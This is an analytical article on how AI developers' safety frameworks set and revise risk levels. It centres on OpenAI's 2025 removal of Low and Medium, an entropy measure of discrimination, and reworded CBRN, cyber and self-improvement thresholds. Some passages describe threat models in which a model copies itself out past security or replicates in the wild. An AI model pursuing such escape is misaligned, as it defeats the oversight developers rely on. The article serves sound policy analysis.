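# Removing and redrawing risk levels in AI developers' safety frameworks

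## What risk levels do and how a revision can change them

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most capable models for and what it does when a model has them. Under most frameworks, the developer gives a model a named risk level, such as High or Critical, in each area of risk and ties safeguards to that level. The safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or theft of the model. The ordered set of levels in one area forms a ladder.

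Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these three policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the time METR updated the comparison in 2025, twelve companies had a framework.

AI developers have removed risk levels from their safety frameworks, as OpenAI did with its two lowest in 2025, and have split, merged, reworded and added others. When every new model is assigned the same level, the level no longer helps anyone tell one model from another. A revision may fix this, or it may only change which level the models share.

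### How a framework works

The developer starts by choosing risk areas. METR found that most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area, the developer works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from something an AI model can do to serious harm. It then uses the threat model to write a capability threshold, which describes what an AI model must be able to do to reach a level.

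Thresholds are mostly written in prose. Microsoft's risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which METR reproduces, are typical. A model is rated Low if it does not respond to dangerous queries or only repeats public information. It is rated Medium if it gives some help to a person with a doctorate in a related field who is working on a known threat. It is rated High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to such an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with a science or engineering education working on a known one. Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives a person compared with a stated baseline. Amazon's baseline is publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. The choice of baseline can determine a model's level. If public tools improve and the baseline improves with them, a model gives less uplift than before, although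 the model itself has not changed.

The developer then tests the model, and may use question sets, practical tasks, or trials that compare people working with and without it. Testers also try to find everything the model can do by training away its refusals or giving it software tools, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Most frameworks set a schedule for testing, typically before release and sometimes also during training and after release.

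Based on the results, the company assigns a level and applies the safeguards that level requires, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy), filters on dangerous requests, or limits on who gets access. Some levels call for halting release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes this arrangement as a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes specified steps if a model reaches the threshold.

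According to the same review, these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Someone at the company has to decide whether test scores amount to "meaningful uplift", and two careful people could decide differently.

### A trigger inside the company and a signal outside it

Risk levels serve two purposes, the first of which is to trigger action inside the company. In a post on the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) called this "an internal forcing function", meaning that staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company works hard to meet a standard it has published because missing it would be embarrassing. On his account, this works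 even if the company keeps the right to change the policy. A published standard also helps teams with different priorities agree on what has to be ready.

Risk levels also inform people outside the company. Customers, governments and rival developers cannot run the developer's tests themselves. They get the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, and the level condenses many pages of it into a word. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Anthropic had also hoped to show other companies and governments the evidence when a model reached an important threshold, and to urge them to act too.

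What a risk level needs to convey depends on whether it is used to put safeguards in place or to inform outside readers. For safeguards, a developer that is unsure which level applies can pick the higher one, and a mistake leads to some unnecessary expense and some annoyed customers. But an outside reader needs to know whether the developer chose the level because it had proof or because it was in doubt, since the level means something different in each case.

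A precautionary designation is a level that a developer assigns because it cannot rule the level out, not because it has shown that the model reached it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers did this in 2025, applying heightened safeguards to models that they could not clear. Karnofsky writes of a "grey zone" in which a developer can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor a convincing case that it is high, and he expects models to stay there for a long time. Levels are also meant to inform others, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made for a weak case when it addressed the rest of the industry. Karnofsky and Anthropic are both defending a change of policy, so they have a reason to stress how hard the old thresholds were to apply. But whatever their motives, if tests leave wide uncertainty and the developer assigns the higher level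 when in doubt, a label of High will cover both proven and unproven cases.

### Designation inflation

Discrimination here means how well a set of risk levels separates models that differ in capability or need different safeguards. Designation inflation occurs when the share of models with an elevated label grows until the label no longer separates them.

The term can apply even when every label is correct. Models improve while a written threshold stays fixed, so most new models from a leading developer will eventually cross it. Precautionary designation can bring the same result sooner. If a developer cannot show through testing that this year's model is below the threshold, it is unlikely to be able to do so for next year's stronger one.

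Something similar happened to a public warning scale in the United States. The government introduced a five-colour terrorism alert after the attacks of September 2001. By April 2011, it had stood at orange for aviation and yellow for the rest of the country for nearly five years (The Washington Times, 2011). The two lowest colours were never used, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. The threat may well have been real throughout, but travellers could not tell one month from another by the colour, and the Department of Homeland Security replaced the five levels with two.

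### Five kinds of revision

A developer whose risk levels no longer distinguish between models can change those levels in several ways. It can also change them for other reasons. The table gives invented examples for a developer whose risk levels for cyberattacks are Low, Medium and High.

| Kind of revision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Merging or removing levels | Low and Medium become a single level, "Below High". |
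| Splitting a level | High becomes High-1, for models that help novices, and High-2, for models that help experts. |
| Inserting a level | A new level, Elevated, goes between Medium and High, with a threshold and safeguards of its own. |
| Rewording a threshold | High changes from "helps a novice carry out an attack" to "helps a novice carry out an attack that free tools do not allow". |
| Taking a risk area off the ladder | The developer stops grading models for help with online fraud and deals with fraud in its terms of use. |

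A split retires a level that already holds models and sorts those models into two groups. An insertion keeps the old level names and adds a new threshold between existing levels. If the neighbouring thresholds don't change, an insertion affects the number of models at each level in the same way as a split.

Rewording is the hardest change to spot from outside. The levels keep their names, so a reader who compares a High rating from before the change with one from after it may not notice that the developer used different criteria. In the invented example, the new wording is stricter, so a model could immediately drop from High to Medium. A developer can also make several of these changes in one document, which makes it harder to tell which of them changed a given model's level.

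### Three tests of discrimination

A set of risk levels can fail to make useful distinctions in three ways, each of which needs its own test: models may cluster at one level, neighbouring levels may require the same safeguards, or the order of the levels may disagree with independent measurements.

For crowding there is a standard measure, the Shannon entropy of information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

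Here p is the share of models at a level, and the sum runs over every level that has at least one model. H is the average amount of information, in bits, that a reader gains from learning the level of a model picked at random. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In a hypothetical set of ten models, one is rated Low, six Medium and three High. Low contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332 bits, Medium 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 and High 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.521, for a total of 1.30 bits. Three levels can yield at most 1.58 bits, when each holds a third of the models.

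| Invented ladder | Models at each level | H in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Low, Medium, High | 1, 6, 3 | 1.30 |
| Low and Medium merged | 7, 3 | 0.88 |
| Every model at High | 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| That crowded High split evenly | 5, 5 | 1.00 |
| The same split, but uneven | 9, 1 | 0.47 |
| The same split, with one half empty | 10, 0 | 0 |

The lower rows show that adding a level does not always add information. When all ten models are at High, splitting that level in two adds a full bit only if five models fall in each new level. If nine fall in one level, the gain is less than half a bit, and if all ten do, there is no gain.

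Merging levels can never raise H, as long as the models otherwise stay where they were. Anyone who knows a model's old level can work out its new one, but not the other way round. As Leinster writes in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), "A deterministic process cannot create new information". *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) gives a rule for calculating the exact loss, which equals the combined share of the merged levels multiplied by the entropy of the division between them. In the example, Low and Medium together hold 0.7 of the models, divided one to six, and the entropy of that division is 0.59 bits. The loss is 0.7 × 0.59, or 0.41 bits, which matches the drop from 1.30 to 0.88 after allowing for rounding. The same rule gives the gain from splitting a level. It also follows that removing an empty level does not change H, since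 no model was assigned to it.

Health researchers have used this measure in the same way. Janssen, Pickard and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D-5L compared to the EQ-5D-3L*, asked 3,919 people to describe their health on a questionnaire with three levels of severity per question and on a new version with five. The average H per question rose from 1.24 to 1.87 bits. The researchers note that H rises only if people use the added levels, so they also report evenness, which is H divided by the maximum that the number of levels allows. H and evenness can move in opposite directions. In the invented merger of Low and Medium, evenness rises from 0.82 to 0.88 but H falls, so the reader learns less.

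H depends only on the share of models at each level, so a high H does not show that the labels are correct. If the developer swapped the labels of its strongest and weakest models, H would stay the same. Assigning High and Low by coin toss would give an H close to one bit, on average, over a large batch of models. Janssen and colleagues warn that the index is "purely descriptive" and unrelated to the content or meaning of what a scale measures.

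A low H also does not prove that the risk levels are badly drawn. On the three-level questionnaire, 442 of 443 students in the sample had no problems with self-care, while stroke patients were spread over the same three levels at 33, 44 and 23 per cent. Ten models may likewise share one label because they are similar. When there are few models, moving just one can also lower H as much as merging two levels. If the single Low model in the example moved up to Medium, H would fall to 0.88, as it does when the developer merges Low and Medium.

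The second test compares the safeguards each level requires. If two levels require the same safeguards, the company has no reason to act differently between them, though an outsider may still learn something from their names. In the brief summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Microsoft's four levels lead to two courses of action: Low and Medium allow release under the company's ordinary programme, while High and Critical call for further review and mitigations. The colour-coded terrorism alert gave citizens no steps to follow at any colour, according to the Heritage Foundation. Safeguards also sometimes define the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that risk thresholds are often implicit in the response a developer has chosen, such as restricting access or delaying a release, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. In such cases, a revision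 that changes the response changes the level, even if the level's wording stays the same.

The remaining step is to check the labels against measurements that were not used to assign them. Janssen and colleagues had most of their participants also mark their health on scales from 0 to 100. People who chose a worse level also gave themselves worse marks, and this held for all 35 consistent pairings of an old level with a new one. The equivalent for AI models would be tests by an outside evaluator in the same risk area. Models at High should do better on these tests than models at Medium, and after a level is split, the upper group should do better than the lower. A general benchmark is a poor substitute, because a model can improve at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone attacking a power grid.

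Outside tests in the right area can also become too easy for the models. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, and a test that every model passes can't show which is more capable. Slower studies in real laboratories could, but Anthropic says that more powerful models are already available by the time one finishes.

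## OpenAI removes Low and Medium in 2025

OpenAI started with four risk levels in December 2023 and removed the lower two, Low and Medium, on 15 April 2025. According to its change log, those two levels had played no part in its work under the framework. Readers can check this claim against the 2023 framework's rules and the labels OpenAI published under it.

### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and carry out AI research. OpenAI set thresholds for Low, Medium, High and Critical risk in each area. It believed tracking gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats" and choose mitigations to suit them.

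The CBRN thresholds, slightly shortened, ran as follows.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine |
| Medium | Meaningfully improve an existing expert's ability to create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
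| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, meaningfully help anyone at all to create a known one, or carry out the whole process with lab equipment and no human |

Few thresholds in the framework contained a number. OpenAI called its levels from Medium upwards "speculative" and expected to refine them as research improved. "We really need to have science," OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

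OpenAI gave every model two scores in each area, one before mitigation and one after. For the first, it tested the most dangerous version of the model it knew how to make, including copies fine-tuned for misuse. For the second, it repeated the tests with the safety measures in place.

If a model's score before mitigation reached High in any area, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to protect the model better against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below.

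OpenAI illustrated the rules with a hypothetical case in which its preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is High in persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, accepts the finding. OpenAI must then delay the release, and it tightens security. Several teams work out mitigations, OpenAI's leadership approves the plan, and the preparedness team tests the model again. If the score has fallen to Medium and an outside auditor confirms it, OpenAI can release the model.

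In this case, Medium was the level the safeguards had to reach. The framework applied the same rules to Low and Medium models.

### What the labels told a reader

OpenAI published the scores in its system cards. By April 2025 it had released findings on six systems, which it lists in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The table shows labels for three of them. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 labels come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025). The o1 labels come from *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which mentions only the two areas in which o1 was Medium.

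| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 (2024) | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

OpenAI also released o3-mini and deep research, which both reason step by step before answering. If the company followed its own rule, neither was above Medium in any area after mitigation.

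In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI added an overall score, which the sample scorecard in the 2023 framework did not have. A model's overall score was the score of its riskiest area, so GPT-4o was Medium overall even though it was Low in three of the four areas. GPT-4.5 was also Medium overall, and by the same rule o1 was too.

Rating a model by its worst area makes sense as a warning, since a model that is harmless in three areas can still be dangerous in the fourth. But it also gives more models the same label. If each area were independently and equally likely to be Low or Medium, only one model in sixteen would be Low overall.

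The labels for individual risk areas were more informative. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in CBRN. It had given experts and novices questions relevant to creating a biological threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse, and concluded that the model did not help enough to warrant a Medium rating. Six months later, GPT-4.5 could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but added that the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments".

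Readers who knew the definitions could tell from the CBRN label's change from Low to Medium that a newer model had moved from textbook knowledge to useful help for experts. They could also look up the next level, which was help for people with basic training. With one model at Low and two at Medium, the CBRN label carries 0.92 bits by the entropy measure, while the overall label carries none because it was the same for all three models. Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but even here, reporting only the worst area loses information.

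Some of the distinctions were small, though. GPT-4o only just reached Medium in persuasion. OpenAI compared articles and chatbots produced with the model against articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI classed the model as "borderline medium". It rated the voice version Low. That version's audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as a human recording, and its conversations 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person.

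In the table, GPT-4o's labels are scores before mitigation, while OpenAI describes GPT-4.5's Medium ratings as scores after mitigation. In the 2023 sample scorecard, mitigations lowered two areas from Medium to Low, but GPT-4.5 remained at Medium in CBRN and persuasion after mitigation.

### Two levels remain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has only two risk levels, High and Critical. High now means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical means that it opens up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also dropped persuasion as a risk area and reworded the thresholds for the others.

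In effect, the framework still has three levels, because OpenAI merged Low and Medium into an unnamed level below High.

OpenAI wrote in the change log that it was removing Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". In its announcement, the company wrote that it had "streamlined levels to two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

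The rules for release changed along with the levels.

| Capability before safeguards | Rule of December 2023 | Rule of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | OpenAI may release the model | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | Release only if mitigations bring the score down to Medium or below | Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | Further development only if mitigations bring the score down to High or below | Safeguards during development as well; until OpenAI has specified them, it halts development |

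Both before and after the 2025 update, OpenAI could release a model with High capability if the safeguards were good enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the change look bigger than it was. They reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and that it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the score after mitigation, while the new rule starts from what the model can do without safeguards.

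Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the requirement is in practice "mostly the same" as bringing the risk down to Medium. He still calls the revision "a rather large retreat on the commitments", partly because OpenAI now states openly that it expects ordinary layers of defence to be enough. He doubts that these defences will hold if a model is well above the threshold.

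OpenAI made a bigger change to how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it had to rerun the tests on the model with safeguards in place and get a score of Medium or below. In 2025 it called this a "flawed approach". One likely flaw is that a model that refuses dangerous requests will score low on the tests, even if a determined user could get round the refusals.

Staff now write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate takes the final decision. The report gives the group more evidence than repeating a test would. But "sufficiently minimize" has no published threshold, whereas Medium had a published definition, though a rough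 one.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one, but the framework's wording is narrower.

The clause, headed "Marginal risk", applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards equivalent to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its required safeguards in that risk area. It must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

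The clause concerns how strong the safeguards must be. Goldman and Kahn are right that it extends to Critical models, and weaker requirements could make it easier to release one. But it does not let OpenAI release a Critical model merely because a rival has done so, and their summary leaves out the clause's conditions. The line they quote from OpenAI's announcement mentions only a "high-risk system" and is less exact than the framework.

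The argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The argument against it is that it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's puts some limit on such a race. If every developer adopted the same clause, none could use it to fall below the least protected model, but all could drop to just above it. When the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets the condition. The main constraint would then be the requirement that overall risk must not rise, and OpenAI assesses this itself. Public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to dispute that assessment.

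### Whether Low and Medium did any work

Judged by the 2023 rules, OpenAI's reason for removing the lower levels is largely correct. A model that moved from Low to Medium triggered no new safeguard and faced no new limit on release. Critics had noticed this before OpenAI said so. A forum post about the GPT-4o card, also titled *GPT-4o system card*, said that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". Low and Medium therefore fail the second test of discrimination, which asks whether neighbouring levels require different safeguards.

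Medium had one function that Low lacked, because a model that scored High had to come down to Medium before release. OpenAI never needed to use Medium this way. It writes in the 2025 framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. "Not operationally involved" therefore fairly describes the sixteen months up to April 2025, but it does not show that Medium would have stayed unused once a model reached High, which OpenAI expected to happen soon.

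The safety work listed in the GPT-4.5 card does not follow the risk labels closely enough to suggest that Medium ratings prompted it, even informally. For the two areas it rated Medium, OpenAI lists filtering some CBRN material out of the training data and training the model to handle political persuasion tasks safely. But it also lists monitoring for cyber threats and research on models that might copy themselves out of the company's control, and it had rated GPT-4.5 Low in both of those areas.

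The lower levels also arguably implied more precision than OpenAI had. The company itself had called the thresholds speculative. GPT-4o was rated Medium for persuasion because of three comparisons out of twelve, so a slightly different set of articles might have made the rating Low. A developer that has to choose between Low and Medium for every model spends time on the choice and publishes a rating that looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

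Mowshowitz accepts that one could call Low and Medium non-functional. Every model was at least Low, everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, and by 2025, he writes, any decent model would be at least Medium. But he argues that the levels helped people think about what different models could do. He had used them to make his own estimates for GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model, on a scale where Low is 1 and Critical is 4. His estimates ranged from 1.5 for persuasion to 2.2 for unknown dangers, with cybersecurity at 2.1. The levels also led him to ask how dangerous Medium was and what might change that, and they let readers see the results in a single chart.

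He concedes more than he needs to. GPT-4.5 was still rated Low in two of the four areas less than two months before the revision, so the area labels had not all become Medium. His decimals are personal guesses, and he put a question mark after one of them. They show that outsiders found the levels useful as a common vocabulary, but not that OpenAI could have measured risk that precisely.

Removing the levels also seems to save little work. Under the 2025 framework, every covered model still goes through automated tests in each area before release, and staff still compile the results in a report. OpenAI just no longer has to decide between Low and Medium and defend the choice.

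OpenAI still provides for early warning internally. It undertakes to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before it has made a formal finding. Outside readers now get less detail. When a model moved from Low to Medium, they could see which model had advanced and in which area. The new framework includes a general warning that OpenAI is "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, which describes the direction of the company's models as a group.

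### What the framework makes OpenAI do

Coggins and colleagues ask what the 2025 framework would actually make OpenAI do. They use affordance theory, which studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder for the people who use it. They sort the framework's provisions by strength, according to whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

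They applied these categories to the provisions for three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the framework's risk areas with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. On their reading, the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of those risks and demands evaluation of none. It also allows the chief executive to release models against the advisory group's advice. They therefore conclude, in the paper's title, that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices.

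Part of that conclusion follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no voluntary policy could require anything, since a company can always disregard its own document. They acknowledge that they examined only this framework, so they can't show that it is weaker than others or than OpenAI's first version. The 2023 version already let leadership decide without the advisory group, and both versions let the board reverse a decision.

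Coggins and colleagues argue that by deleting Medium as operationally irrelevant, OpenAI encourages the release of models that have "Medium" capabilities for severe harm without additional safeguards. This is a weak account of what changed. The sentence in the change log explains why OpenAI removed the terms Low and Medium but does not mention release. OpenAI could already release Medium models under the old rules, as it did with o1, their own example. A Medium rating in CBRN also meant that a model could help existing experts with known threats, a risk that OpenAI considered limited.

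Their recommendation that OpenAI require safeguards at a lower threshold than High is more convincing. A developer can delete a level that changes no decision, but it can also attach a decision to it. OpenAI could have made the data filtering and monitoring listed in the GPT-4.5 card formal requirements at Medium. It would then have had a reason to separate Medium models from Low ones, and outsiders would have known what it had promised to do before a model reached High. However, OpenAI would have had to apply stricter rules to models it believed were safe to release, based on thresholds it considered speculative.

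### Test scores in place of labels

The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to publishing information on each major release, including its capability evaluations in every risk area and its reasons for the release. OpenAI may summarise or redact this information where necessary. In principle, readers could use the test results to make the comparisons they once made using the labels.

OpenAI had already been publishing test results next to the labels, so the revision removed one source of information without replacing it. Still, the results are often more informative than the labels were. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both rated Low in cybersecurity but scored quite differently on hacking challenges.

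| Share of challenges solved | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school level | 19% | 53% |
| Collegiate level | 0% | 16% |
| Professional level | 1% | 2% |

The comparison is rough because GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and GPT-4.5 had twelve, and the sets of challenges may have differed. Still, two extra attempts are unlikely to explain a rise from 19 to 53 per cent. Test scores can also distinguish between models that share a Medium rating, which makes them a better guide than the labels for ranking models. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of its preparedness tests, although GPT-4.5 and o1 had the same labels in CBRN and persuasion.

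Test scores are a poor guide to how close a model is to High. A reader can't tell whether solving 53 per cent of high-school challenges puts a model halfway to High or nowhere near it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", test results it decides in advance to treat as a sign that a model may have reached a level, but the framework doesn't give the figures. With them, readers could track a model's progress towards High more closely than they could with Low and Medium. They still couldn't be certain of the outcome, because OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

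Results from before and after the revision are even harder to compare because OpenAI also changed how it tests models. In 2023 it committed to testing copies of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In 2025 it committed to testing a version that rarely refuses, and it mentions fine-tuning as a step to take if it plans to release the model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" in this respect, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. A model tested without fine-tuning may score lower than it would have under the earlier method, even though an attacker could get just as much out of it.

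Readers also depend on OpenAI to publish a safety report at all. Goldman and Kahn write that the company released GPT-4.1 without one in the week of the revision, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told them that developers had published some safety reports months late and others not at all.

The first models released under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* states that neither model reaches High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI, none of its earlier models had posed a severe risk either. Readers have to work out from the test results whether o3 is closer to High than GPT-4o was.

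## OpenAI rewords High and Critical and drops persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI kept only two of its risk levels, High and Critical, and reworded their thresholds in every risk area, making some easier for a model to reach and others harder. By OpenAI's own account, none of its models could yet pose a severe risk, so the new wording did not move any of them to a different level, but it changed what later models would have to be able to do to reach High or Critical. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped grading persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and most of what it had called model autonomy.

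### The old and new thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 thresholds with those in its 2025 framework. The 2023 thresholds for biology and chemistry also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Threshold | 2023 | 2025 | Reaching it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | An expert can develop "a novel threat vector", or anyone with basic training can create a threat | A "novice" with a basic technical background can create a known threat | Harder by one route, easier by the other |
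| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model completes the whole process without a human | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the whole process without a human | Harder |
| Cybersecurity, High | The model develops proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Probably easier |
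| Cybersecurity, Critical | The model develops exploits "across all software projects", or novel attacks from a high-level goal | The model develops exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks from a high-level goal | Easier |
| Autonomy or self-improvement, High | The model completes open-ended machine-learning tasks that are "a significant step" towards self-improvement | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" would | Not comparable |
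| Autonomy or self-improvement, Critical | The model survives and replicates in the wild, copies itself out past security, or does AI research "fully autonomously" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up AI progress fivefold for several months | Harder |

In 2023 the levels marked degrees of danger, and Critical was "the maximal level of concern". The 2025 distinction between adding to existing threats and opening new ones explains most of the changes in biology. A model that could help anyone at all create a known threat was Critical in 2023 but is now High, because the threat already exists. A model that could help an expert develop a novel threat was High in 2023. That ability now makes a model Critical, but it counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, comparable to the agents in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control.

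A model that could help an expert develop a weaker novel threat, but could not help novices, was therefore High under the 2023 wording and is below High under the new wording. The 2023 version included this case because OpenAI saw a weak novel threat as "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats".

High in biology now covers a wider range of models. Its lower bound is still help for people with basic training, but it also includes some models that the 2023 wording would have placed at Critical.

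### "All software projects" becomes "many" systems

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria, and OpenAI reworded one of them. The reworded criterion concerns zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. In 2023, the model had to develop working exploits "of all severity levels, across all software projects", without human intervention. In 2025, OpenAI replaced "across all software projects" with "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The other criterion kept its exact wording and requires the model to devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

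If the 2023 threshold is taken literally, a single program that withstood attack would have kept a model below it, and testers would have had to try the model on all the software in the world to confirm that it had reached the threshold. They can at least try to test the 2025 version by choosing a set of hardened systems and counting how many the model breaks into.

The new wording is also easier to satisfy. Any model that can break all software can break many hardened systems, but the reverse may not hold. The other route to the threshold did not change, so any model that met the old threshold also meets the new one, and some models meet only the new one. The number of additional models depends on how many systems count as "many", which OpenAI does not specify. Its explanation of the risk, printed beside the threshold, still refers to exploits "for all software".

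The change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". That meets the 2025 wording of the zero-day route but not the 2023 wording, though Astra might still have qualified in 2023 by the other route. The wording may soon change again. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework.

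The comparison is less clear-cut for High, though the new wording probably makes it easier to reach overall. The targets became easier, since "reasonably hardened" replaced "hardened" and "operationally relevant" flaws replaced "high-value" exploits. In 2023 OpenAI had set the bar above weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply, reasoning that help with those would not remove a bottleneck. But the new wording also requires actual exploitation, whereas in 2023 a proof of concept, which only demonstrates that an attack is possible, was enough. A model that can write proofs of concept but do nothing more therefore no longer qualifies as High.

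### From autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI defined High for AI research in 2023 by which tasks a model could do, and in 2025 by how much it helped the company's researchers. A model might therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, it might give every researcher as much help as an assistant would by fixing thousands of small, well-specified problems, without ever completing an open-ended task. Or it might complete such a task but cost too much to run for every researcher.

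OpenAI made Critical harder to reach. In 2023 a model qualified if it could do AI research by itself, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI now looks for either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", so a model that worked alone at the level of an ordinary scientist would no longer qualify. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, measured by how long it takes to advance a generation, such as from o1 to o3.

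OpenAI's example of this faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. Three months at the faster pace would produce about three new generations of models. If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator alone, it would recognise Critical, and halt development for lack of safeguards, only after those three generations. The leading indicator should give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman".

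### The 2021 and 2024 baselines

In 2023 OpenAI did not date the tools it used as a baseline for measuring uplift. For biology it referred only to "existing resources", which could be read to include chatbots released the year before. In 2025 it set the baseline for High in biology as "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. For High in self-improvement, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. The threshold for High in cybersecurity refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date.

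This example uses invented figures to illustrate the effect of a fixed date. Suppose OpenAI asks novices to plan a laboratory procedure and treats a gain of 20 percentage points as meaningful.

| Tools | Novices who succeed | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the best earlier tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 25% | 15 points | 15 points |
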